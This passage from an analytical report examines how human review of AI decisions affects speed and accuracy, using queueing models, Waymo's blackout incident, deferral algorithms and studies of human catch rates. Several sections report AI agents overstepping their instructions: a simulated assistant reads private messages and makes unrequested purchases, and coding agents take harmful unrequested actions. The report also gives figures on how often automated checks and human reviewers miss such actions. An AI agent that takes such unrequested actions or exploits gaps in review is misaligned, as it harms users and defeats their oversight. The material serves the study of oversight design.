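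Waymo said in its own reply to the senator, published alongside Interiano's, that the average time from when a car sends a request to when it receives advice is "a matter of seconds". This broader measure includes transmission both ways and the agent's review. It is still an average, so it doesn't show how long the slowest answers take. Waymo can be this fast because its agents are on duty waiting for requests, and many of the questions are simple, such as whether a car is clean.

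*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring both how long a person takes to respond to the handoff (time to acknowledgment) and how long that person takes to be able to take over properly (time to competent control). Someone who opens an alert within five seconds may need another ten minutes to work out what the agent has done. Time to competent control is harder to measure because an evaluator has to define competent control for each kind of task.

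Better alerts and staffing reduce the time to acknowledgment without affecting the decision. The time a reviewer needs to understand a case is harder to shorten, because a hurried reviewer may read less. Suppose the payment reviewer spends three of the four minutes reading the customer's history. A clear summary that saved one of those minutes would reduce the service's mean response time from 10.4 to 8 seconds. The summary would still have to include whatever made the payment suspicious.

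### How long agents wait for their users

Unlike payment reviewers, who are on shift, the user of a programming agent may be in a meeting or asleep while the agent waits. TraceLab provides unusually detailed data on how long these waits last. Zhu and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Washington, collected logs of their own everyday work with Claude Code and Codex. The original dataset covers 43 developers and 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. Both agents record the time of every event, so the researchers could measure the gap between each user message and the event immediately before it.

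The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now reports on a larger public dataset, in which the median human wait is about 86 seconds, the 90th percentile is about 15 minutes and the 99th is about 11 hours. One user resumed a session after 31 days. Waits of more than an hour make up only about 5% of waits but about 90% of all idle time. The earlier dataset in the paper had the same median, but its 90th percentile was 20.6 minutes and its 99th was 13.9 hours, so the figures for the slowest waits depend on whose sessions are included.

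Waiting for humans takes up 91.6% of all session time in the public dataset, according to SyFI TraceLab. Much of that is nights and weekends, but the share was still 64.3% when the researchers capped each gap at an hour. The agents took a median of 26 seconds to complete a request.

These waits cover every user message, including new instructions and second thoughts as well as approvals. They also include time when people had left for the day or were usefully reading what the agent wrote. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how long an approval takes, but they give a good indication of how long a question can go unanswered when nobody is responsible for answering it promptly.

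For about 253,000 Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues measured the gap between each call's total time and the time the tool spent running. The gap was 0.13 seconds at the median, 0.24 seconds at the 90th percentile and 10 seconds at the 99th. They suspect that approvals, by people or software, explain the long tail, but the logs don't separate approvals from other overhead such as starting a command, so this remains a guess. It would fit the percentile rule, because a small share of calls that need a person would raise the 99th percentile without changing the 90th.

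Long waits matter even when they are rare. TraceLab's agents waited an average of 39.5 minutes. If the payment service had no reviewers on shift and its escalated payments had the same waits, its mean response time would be about 95 seconds, nine times the original figure. The 99th percentile would be only around five minutes, because 70% to 80% of TraceLab's waits end within that time. A service that reported only this percentile would look almost as fast as one with staff on duty. But the 99.9th percentile would be more than an hour, so at least six payments an hour would wait that long.

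How long a question delays the work also depends on when the agent asks it. A question asked at the start, while the user is still at the keyboard, may add a minute or two, but the same question at 11 p.m. can hold up all later work until morning. One of Nuro's engineers told Vorwerck about an agent that started at 10 p.m., ran until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. One unanswered question soon after the start would have wasted most of that night.

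### What removing the prompts gained

In August 2026, Claude Code's default for individual and team subscribers changed from having a person approve each action to having an automated classifier check it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A person is therefore usually consulted only after the classifier has blocked something, rather than before nearly every action.

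Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. This measures how often people have to step in, so it does not mean that work gets done nine times faster. Removing an interruption that took two seconds to dismiss saves only those two seconds, although it may also let the user do something else.

The figure for output is more modest. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted the new mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes). If the whole gain came from removing delays, those delays would previously have taken a fifth of working time. That is plausible, but the new mode was optional, and the people who chose it might have produced more code anyway, since they may have been more experienced or had more work that suited an agent. A count of pull requests also doesn't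 measure their size or quality. The figure supports the claim that frequent prompts slow people down, but it's weak evidence for how much.

The classifier rarely steps in at the software company Gusto, where about 10% of session transcripts contained at least one block. Nuro's earlier prototype sent about 10% of individual actions to a person, which implies far more interruptions because a session can contain dozens of actions.

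### Who keeps the speed

Thresholds keep most single decisions fast if the escalation rate stays low. They help much less with long tasks, and not at all with cases that go to a person. Some customers may also wait often even when the overall rate is low. Suppose new customers make 10% of the service's payments but account for half of those it escalates. One in five of their payments then goes to a reviewer, compared with about one in 45 for everyone else. The 95th percentile response time is 0.2 seconds for the service as a whole but more than four minutes for new customers.

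Regular customers are also more likely to face a delay than the 4% rate suggests. If every payment has the same chance of escalation, someone who makes 25 payments a month has a 64% chance of at least one escalation that month, and will average about one a month.

Even a system that escalates many cases can be much faster than a fully manual process. Guda and colleagues describe a system that checks the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. Before the company introduced agents, the median case took two to three days. Afterwards, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers and finished within a week. With 20% of cases escalated, the 90th percentile depends on how long human review takes, even though the median case is handled automatically.

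Some applicants in the slow group may have waited longer than they would have before. The published figures can't confirm this, because the old median doesn't show how long difficult cases used to take. Some applications went to reviewers because the agent received only a fixed set of fields from each document, and these didn't include the information it needed to decide. Extracting more fields would move some of those applicants into the fast group, but would not help those who remained in the queue.

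How much a delay matters also depends on what the customer expected. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey were allowed response times of minutes or longer. Only 5 of the 20 cases it examined in detail needed answers in real time, including voice agents. Many of the others do background work such as preparing requests for insurance approval, where practitioners said that an agent taking minutes is still ten times faster than a person. A four-minute review would be tolerable for much of this work, but an 11-hour wait would cancel the speed advantage. A voice agent that went silent for four minutes would lose the caller, so a fast 95th percentile is not enough for a voice service if one call in a hundred waits that long.

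## Review queues, backlogs and changing thresholds

Escalated payments wait longer for a reviewer when the reviewers are busier. At the payment service's usual utilisation of 80%, the wait is about 15 seconds, but a modest rise in escalations can increase it to minutes.

### Waits near full capacity

Queues form because payments arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than others. If payments arrived at exactly even intervals and every review took exactly four minutes, no payment would have to wait, even at 96% utilisation. In practice, several payments sometimes arrive together and a queue forms. Reviewers can't use idle time in quiet spells to work ahead, because a payment can't be reviewed before it arrives. With plenty of spare capacity, they soon clear each queue. Near full capacity, a queue lasts much longer, and the next burst of payments often arrives before it has cleared.

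The standard way to calculate the wait is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. It applies when cases arrive at random and independently, wait in order of arrival and never give up. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Let N be the number of reviewers and a the arrival rate multiplied by the mean review time, which is the average number of reviewers at work. Utilisation, ρ, is a/N. Then

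X = (aᴺ / N!) × 1 / (1 − ρ)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

chance of having to wait = X / (S + X)

mean wait = chance of having to wait / (capacity − arrival rate)

For the payment service, N is 20 and a is 16. The chance of having to wait is about 26% and the spare capacity is 60 cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.26/60 of an hour, or 15 seconds.

| Escalation rate | Cases an hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
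|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 180 | 60% | 2% | Under 1 second |
| 4% | 240 | 80% | 26% | 15 seconds |
| 4.4% | 264 | 88% | 48% | 48 seconds |
| 4.8% | 288 | 96% | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 4.95% | 297 | 99% | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 5% | 300 | 100% | Rises towards 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the share of cases sent for review from 4% to 4.8% gives reviewers a fifth more work and makes the mean wait about 16 times as long. Spare capacity falls from 60 cases an hour to 12, which alone makes the wait five times as long, and the chance that a case has to wait triples. At 5%, reviewers could keep up only if they were never idle, so the queue has no stable length. At 5.5%, the queue grows by about 30 cases an hour.

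At an escalation rate of 4.8%, the service's mean response time has risen from 10.4 seconds to 23 seconds, but its 95th percentile response time does not reveal the slowdown. Among escalated payments, the 95th percentile wait for a reviewer has risen from less than two minutes to 14 minutes. Two extra reviewers would bring the mean wait for a reviewer back down to about 37 seconds.

Sharing one queue also greatly reduces waiting. If each of the 20 reviewers had a separate queue and the same 80% utilisation, the mean wait would be 16 minutes. With four specialist teams of five, it would be a little over two minutes. A service that divides its reviewers by type of payment, perhaps because specialists catch more errors, therefore makes payments wait longer for review.

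The spread of review times matters as well. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula for a queue with a single server:

mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + V) / 2 × mean service time

Here V is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. V is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution. A few hour-long investigations among many short reviews can push V well above 1, which lengthens waits even if the average review time stays the same. The congestion factor, ρ / (1 − ρ), is 4 at 80% utilisation and 24 at 96%. Treating a whole team as one very fast server overstates the wait at moderate loads, giving 48 seconds for the payment service at 80%, but the error shrinks near full capacity.

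Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on errors that escape review and come back as work for the same people. With the catch rate and wrongful-overturn rate assumed earlier, the payment service still makes 87 wrong decisions an hour. If one in ten led to a complaint that took a reviewer 20 minutes, complaints would occupy about three reviewers and utilisation would rise from 80% to almost 95%. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the whole task by hand, and AI handles a large enough share of the tasks.

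### One hour of doubled escalations

The Erlang C table describes long-run averages at a steady rate. Suppose the payment service's escalation rate doubles to 8% for one hour. Reviewers receive 480 cases and handle 300, which leaves 180 waiting. The last case to arrive in that hour waits 180/300 of an hour, or 36 minutes. When escalations return to normal, reviewers reduce the backlog by only 60 cases an hour, so clearing it takes three hours.

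Over those four hours, 1,200 escalated payments arrive and wait 18 minutes on average. Of these, 720 arrive after the surge has ended. A service that normally ran at 4.8% would recover far more slowly, because it would have less of the spare capacity that looks wasteful on an ordinary day. The same doubling would leave 276 cases waiting, and with spare capacity of only 12 cases an hour, the backlog would take 23 hours to clear.

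The cost threshold has to change too. For a payment with a 36-minute wait and a four-minute review, the 40-minute delay costs £20 at £0.50 a minute, and the review itself costs £2. K rises from £4 to £22, and the threshold from the cost rule rises from 12% to (0.05 + 0.22) / 0.75, or 36%. The payments that reviewers normally see have, on average, a 25% chance of a wrong proposal, so skipping review would now be better for many of them. Bartolucci and Vivo's model gives the same response: when a queue builds, a reviewer minimising total cost checks fewer cases and spends less time on each, which reduces scrutiny when it may matter most.

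Even 36% is too low in one respect, because it is based only on the payment's own wait. Each added case also delays every case behind it by 12 seconds until the backlog clears. The right-hand column below includes those delays, assuming normal escalations continue at 240 an hour.

| Cases already waiting | Payment's own wait | Threshold counting its own wait | Threshold counting everyone's wait |
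|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12% | 12% |
| 20 | 4 minutes | 15% | 25% |
| 60 | 12 minutes | 20% | 52% |
| 180 | 36 minutes | 36% | No payment qualifies |

With 180 cases waiting, adding another increases the total waiting time by three hours, which costs £90. That is nearly as much as the £100 error the review might prevent, and the reviewer catches only 70% of errors. If the service raised its threshold for all payments, fewer payments would join the queue and it would clear sooner, so the best threshold lies between those in the last two columns. A service following such a rule would seldom let its backlog reach 180.

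*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that institutions that ration human review of AI output must control how much enters the queue as well as cap the work reviewers do in each period, because the cap alone does not limit the backlog. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers finish cases, so an unlimited backlog means an unlimited delay.

### The San Francisco blackout

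If escalations were independent, the hourly number would usually be within about 30 of its average of 240, and the doubled hour described above, with 480 escalations, would be practically impossible. Surges of that size come from a cause that affects many cases at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo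 suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. One car could make several stops, so some later reports were wrong to give the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could handle most of them, and the trouble came from a minority of doubtful cases that arrived close together.

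A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City records identify 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number of reports came between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which is consistent with a backlog of old cases remaining after new arrivals fell.

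Before Waymo had explained the cause, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor handling of requests might be partly to blame. Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a company that assigns and prioritises requests badly can suffer "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to free particular cars first. This queue is worse than the one in the payment example, where waiting cases do not create new ones, because a stationary car can cause the next car to stop. The payment queue would grow in the same way if customers who were kept waiting submitted the same payment again.

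Fortune quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. The payment service's figures also support acting early, since stopping the surge after 20 minutes would have cut the backlog from 180 cases to 60 and the time to clear it from three hours to one.

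Waymo's changes affect different parts of the queue:

- An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so staff can respond before a long backlog forms.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out. The cars in it receive that information and send fewer requests.
- Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had created a triage system to prioritise problems, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.
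- Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, though it gave no number for the extra staff, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported.

Marking the region is probably the most effective of these, because it removes the common cause of the requests. It also appears to involve some change in the threshold, since Waymo said it had established its confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. Fewer requests need not mean more risk if the added information makes the software more accurate at dark signals. But if the software only sends requests less often, some of the risk from delayed reviews is replaced by the risk of unreviewed driving mistakes. Waymo has not published figures that would separate these effects.

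Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that in November 2026 Waymo paused all service in San Francisco before a series of storms, after its cars had caused traffic backups in flooding the previous week. Barmann does not report whether remote assistance was slow during the flooding. Pausing service in advance prevents a surge of requests for remote assistance, but it also means the cars carry no passengers.

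### An admission rule based on the queue

Waymo's staff decided when to suspend service, but an automated system can also adjust its own threshold continuously as the queue changes. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) designed a rule that does this for social media, where posts far outnumber reviewers. They cite 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

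In their model, the software can see a post's type, such as its format or the presence of a sensitive word, but only a human reviewer can see how harmful the individual post is. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody views it. A harmful post does damage in every period it stays up, and removing a harmless post has a cost in every period it stays down. The rule, called BACID, works as follows:

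1. When a post arrives, the software keeps or removes it, whichever has the lower expected loss for that type. The choice takes effect at once.
2. The software multiplies the expected loss per period from that choice, r, by the post's lifetime, ℓ. The product is the expected loss if nobody ever reviews the post.
3. It multiplies rℓ by a fixed weight, β, and compares the result with Q, the number of posts of the same type already waiting. It sends the post for review if βrℓ is at least Q.
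4. To choose the next post for review, it multiplies each type's queue length by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. It takes the oldest post from the type with the highest product.

Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(number of types × longest lifetime). With two types and lifetimes of 100 periods, β is about 0.07. If r is 0.5 for one type, βrℓ is about 3.5, so the system sends a new post of that type for review only when three or fewer are waiting. If r is 0.05 for the other type, βrℓ is about 0.35, so a new post goes to review only when none is waiting. The rule therefore limits every queue, and allows longer queues for types where a mistake does more harm. It needs no forecast of how many posts or reviewers there will be.

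Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with simpler policies in an example where one post arrives in each period and the reviewer can finish one every two periods on average. Using only software leaves the reviewer idle when they could have checked half the posts. Sending everything to the reviewer makes the queue grow steadily until many posts reach the end of their lifetimes before anyone sees them. Under both policies, the excess loss relative to an ideal use of the reviewer's time grows in proportion to the lifetime of a post. BACID's guaranteed limit on excess loss grows only with the square root of the lifetime, so posts that last four times as long at most double the limit. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed deterministic policy can improve on this square-root growth.

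A static threshold can do as badly as using only software, because every post in some period may fall just outside it while reviewers sit idle. A threshold based on average harm can also prioritize the wrong types of post. Some types look clearly harmless on average but contain a few very harmful posts, and such a type can deserve review more than a borderline type whose posts are all mildly good or mildly bad.

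Two assumptions limit how far BACID applies to payments. The first is that reviewers never make mistakes, so sending more cases to an idle reviewer never does harm, whereas in the payment service it could. The second is that waiting does harm only when the software's first choice was wrong, since a harmless post stays online while it waits. An escalated payment does not go through until someone decides, so the delay also affects genuine customers. A payment version of the rule would need to account for that harm, and would therefore admit fewer cases.

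### Learning from completed reviews

The basic version of BACID requires knowing how harmful each type of post is. A real system has to learn this, and it can learn only from the posts that people review. In an example from Lykouris and Weng, half of text posts are harmful, and the system starts with this figure. It has no such figure for videos, 95% of which are harmful. Text posts always have the longer queue, so reviewers never reach a video, and the system keeps all videos online because it has no evidence about them. Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a separate queue for posts whose review would improve the system's estimates of harm. Reviewers take these posts first, but the queue holds only one at a time, so these posts can't take up all the reviewers' capacity.

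*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) presents a different learning rule for language models that answer questions and can pass them to human experts. The model's confidence can be, for example, the number of repeated attempts that gave the same answer. Its accuracy at each confidence level is unknown in advance. The system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it defers to an expert, and only once the expert has finished the review, which may be much later.

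Their algorithm is called KL-PBD, where the last three letters stand for "pessimistic Bellman deferral". For each question it takes these steps:

1. It adds the results of any reviews that experts have completed since the last question. Questions still in the queue do not count.
2. For each confidence level, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. With no completed reviews, the estimate is zero.
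3. It looks at the current backlog, b, and the confidence level of the new answer.
4. It calculates M(b), the cost of adding one more question to the queue. This includes the price of the review and the expected increase in all future costs, including longer waits for others.
5. It defers if the cautious accuracy estimate is below 1 − M(b)/E, where E is the cost of a wrong answer.

If an error costs £100 and adding a question to the queue costs £10, the system defers when its accuracy estimate is below 90%. If a backlog raises the second cost from £10 to £40, the system defers only below 60%. M(b) corresponds to the last column of the surge table, since both measure the delay that one case causes for others. The threshold also depends on how much time remains, because a question added near the end of the period delays fewer later ones.

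The cautious estimate rises slowly as reviews accumulate. In a run of 50,000 questions, a confidence level with nine right answers in the first ten reviews gets an estimate of only about 16%. With 90 right out of 100 the estimate is about 68%, and with 900 out of 1,000 it is about 84%. Using the observed 90% from the start would be risky because, after a few lucky results, the system might stop deferring answers at that level and would then never receive the evidence to correct itself. The cautious estimate keeps the system deferring answers until the evidence is strong, but M(b) makes it defer fewer when the queue is long.

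Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics and medical exam questions answered by Qwen models. They compared it with a rule that learned from reviews but ignored the queue. Accounting for the queue did not help when experts could finish each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when experts were slower. The experts in these tests always gave the right answer, so the results do not show how much managing the queue would help with fallible reviewers, whose accuracy may also change with their workload.

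KL-PBD also relies on the model's accuracy at each confidence level staying constant. In the payment service, a new type of fraud would change that accuracy. With a 36-minute queue, the first informative reviews would finish more than half an hour after the fraud began, and older results would still dominate the estimates.

### When errors come in clusters

Both rules send fewer cases to people as the queue grows. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, November 2026) instead supports more human involvement when an agent has recently had trouble. The paper considers a person who supervises one AI agent on a long project and can temporarily take over. An agent's early mistake can mislead its later steps. In one recorded session, a programming agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a necessary setup step was missing.

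Yan and colleagues first tested whether past errors help to predict new ones. They fitted models to logs from programming agents and evaluated them on 78 further sessions containing 52 errors. Models that temporarily raised the estimated chance of an error after each previous one predicted these errors better than models that did not use past errors. The same was true in a second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions, including 270 failures. This is useful but limited evidence that errors cluster, because the analysis was exploratory, the researchers' labels for the programming errors were provisional, and better prediction does not prove that one error caused the next.

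They then built a simulation in which errors cluster and human checking weakens the clustering. The controller chooses how urgently to switch between human and AI control and how much effort to spend on checking. It keeps a fading memory of recent errors, and it pays for human time and for each handover. The trained controller achieved a better balance of quality, risk and cost than either permanent human control or permanent AI control. When Yan and colleagues increased the strength of clustering, it used more human time:

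| Strength of clustering | Share of time under human control, starting with the AI |
|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0.9% |
| Baseline | 46.4% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 73.6% |

The conflict with the queueing rules arises partly because each model leaves something out. Yan and colleagues model one person and one project, so taking control never keeps another project waiting. When they raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the share of human time fell from 76.0% to 13.7% for projects that started with the AI. A long queue would act much like a higher fixed cost, so their controller would probably also use people less if it had to share them among projects. BACID and KL-PBD account for the reviewer time that a burst of cases takes up, but not for what the burst might reveal about the system's reliability.

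In the cost rule, a recent cluster of errors should raise p, the estimated chance that the next proposal is wrong, while a backlog should raise K, the cost of human review. Whether a case still goes to a person depends on which rises more.

The payment service's escalations might double for two reasons. A shop might hold an unusual sale, causing the software to flag hundreds of genuine payments, each with a true error risk of 5%. Reviewing them would lose £5.25 each even without a queue, so the service should correct its estimates and let them through, much as Waymo now tells its cars about a blackout. Alternatively, an organised fraud might produce payments with a 40% risk, which is still above the 36% threshold that counts only a payment's own wait. Reviewing each one promptly would save £21 after the cost of the review, so an extra reviewer handling 15 an hour would save £315 an hour.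 The service should then call in more reviewers if it can.

With a fixed number of reviewers, the conflict remains. Suppose a payment's risk rises from 15% to 30% during the attack, while the backlog raises the threshold from 12% to 36%. The payment would have gone to a reviewer on an ordinary day, but now it goes through without review, although it is twice as likely to be wrong. That may be the cheapest choice for this payment given the queue, but its expected cost has risen from £12.75 to £30. If many payments are in that position and no more reviewers are available, it may be better to stop accepting the affected type of payment for a while, as Waymo did with rides.

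Telling the two kinds of surge apart requires prompt evidence about errors. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees incidents as they occur, but a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains days later. Raising the threshold makes this harder, because fewer reviews reveal fewer outcomes just when the old estimates are least reliable. The priority slot in Lykouris and Weng's learning rule suggests a modest safeguard. The payment service could reserve 15 of its 300 reviews an hour, or 5% of its capacity, for a sample of the suspicious payments it would otherwise let through. At a true risk of 5%, fewer than one of those 15 proposals to let a payment through would be wrong on average, while at 40% about six would be, so the service would usually have a fair idea within an hour or so of which surge it was facing.

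## How often the reviewer is right, and how workload changes that

At the assumed catch rate of 70%, the payment service's reviewers correct 42 of the 60 wrong proposals they see in an hour and miss 18. At the assumed wrongful-overturn rate of 5%, they also overturn 9 of the 180 correct ones. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions from 120 an hour to 87 (120 − 42 + 9).

If the catch rate is only 13.6%, as in a 2026 experiment with programmers, the reviewers correct about 8 errors and still add 9. The total number of errors rises slightly, to about 121, and 240 payments an hour wait four minutes for no benefit.

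Reviewers see three correct proposals for every wrong one, so their catch rate must be more than three times their wrongful-overturn rate to reduce errors. This minimum ratio rises as errors become rarer. It is seven among payments with a one in eight chance of error, and 49 across all 6,000 payments, of which 2% have wrong proposals. If the service had enough staff to review every payment with the usual catch and wrongful-overturn rates, reviewers would correct 84 errors and add 294, leaving 330 wrong decisions an hour, nearly three times the 120 with no review.

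### Approving an agent's commands

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made automated checking the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

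The testers rejected the command in 143 cases. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how far the two overlapped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so the testers added almost nothing.

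Testers also caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as clicking through them faster.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a piece of work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although they may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because it contains an error.

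In this experiment, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in an announcement promoting that product. The testers' own code was not at risk, so they may have reviewed less carefully than they would with their own code, though knowing they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. These problems are unlikely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. But they are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to a bank's fraud staff, who review cases for a living and have minutes to examine each one.

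In a second, weaker comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of harm.

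The automated check makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version with two stages. A fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, allows or flags each action, and a slower stage reconsiders the flagged ones. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

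Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when a missed error is disastrous. In the earlier example of an agent deleting records, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would raise the threshold for review from below 0.1% to about 0.5%. Asking a person is still worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 200 is wrong and no better check exists.

### Overreaching assistants and hidden defects

People did much better in a study of everyday users. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of granting permission:

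| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Share of all overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Model allows some actions and refers the rest | 44 | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Person sets four rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

Participants who had to review every action also refused about 6% of the necessary ones. In the payment service's terms, their catch rate was 60% and their wrongful-overturn rate was 6%, not far from the assumed 70% and 5%. Excluding one action, the assistant's offer to call the airport to confirm the flight, raises the catch rate to 68%. Nobody had requested the call, but few people would mind it, and 88% approved it.

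The third design blocked the least. Participants could tell the assistant to allow, ask about or never take each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. The approval rate was high partly because people who chose "never" for a type of action no longer saw prompts about it, but that can't explain why 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead under this design. Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't reliably reflect how well they were protected.

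The study took about 11 minutes per person and put no real money or data at risk. Yan also assigned a group recruited late only to the third design, though the result was similar without them.

Hidden errors in finished work seem harder to catch than overreaching actions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a programming agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied checks on two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect on two. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), although they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

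Most of the failures did not come from skipping the check. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the compulsory test:

- In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example.
- In 40 cases, it addressed a risk specific to the task.
- In 35 of those 40, it produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30 of those 35, the participant recognised what the evidence meant, and in 26 then fixed the defect.

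Two more fixes were made in other ways. One defect was in billing code that ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not expose it, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer can therefore work diligently and still check the wrong thing. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. The fix rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers planted.

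The next table applies these rates to one hour of the payment service. It uses the assumed 5% rate of wrongful overturns where a study did not measure one.

| Rates taken from | Catch rate | Wrongful-overturn rate | Wrong decisions left per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 70% | 5% | 87 |
| Yan, person approves every action | 60% | 6% | 95 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 39% | 5% (assumed) | 105 |
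| Anthropic, paid testers | 13.6% | 5% (assumed) | 121 |
| Anthropic, earlier automated check | 83% | 0.4% | 71 |

None of these people were reviewing payments, so the last column is only an illustration. It still shows how much wrongful overturns matter. The automated check would add fewer than one error an hour, while the human reviewers would add around ten.

### When people improve on the machine

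*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations). They did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

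The second result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also performed worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved choosing between set options, as a payment reviewer does. On tasks that involved creating something, they performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

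Two tasks from a single experiment, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both, illustrate the pattern:

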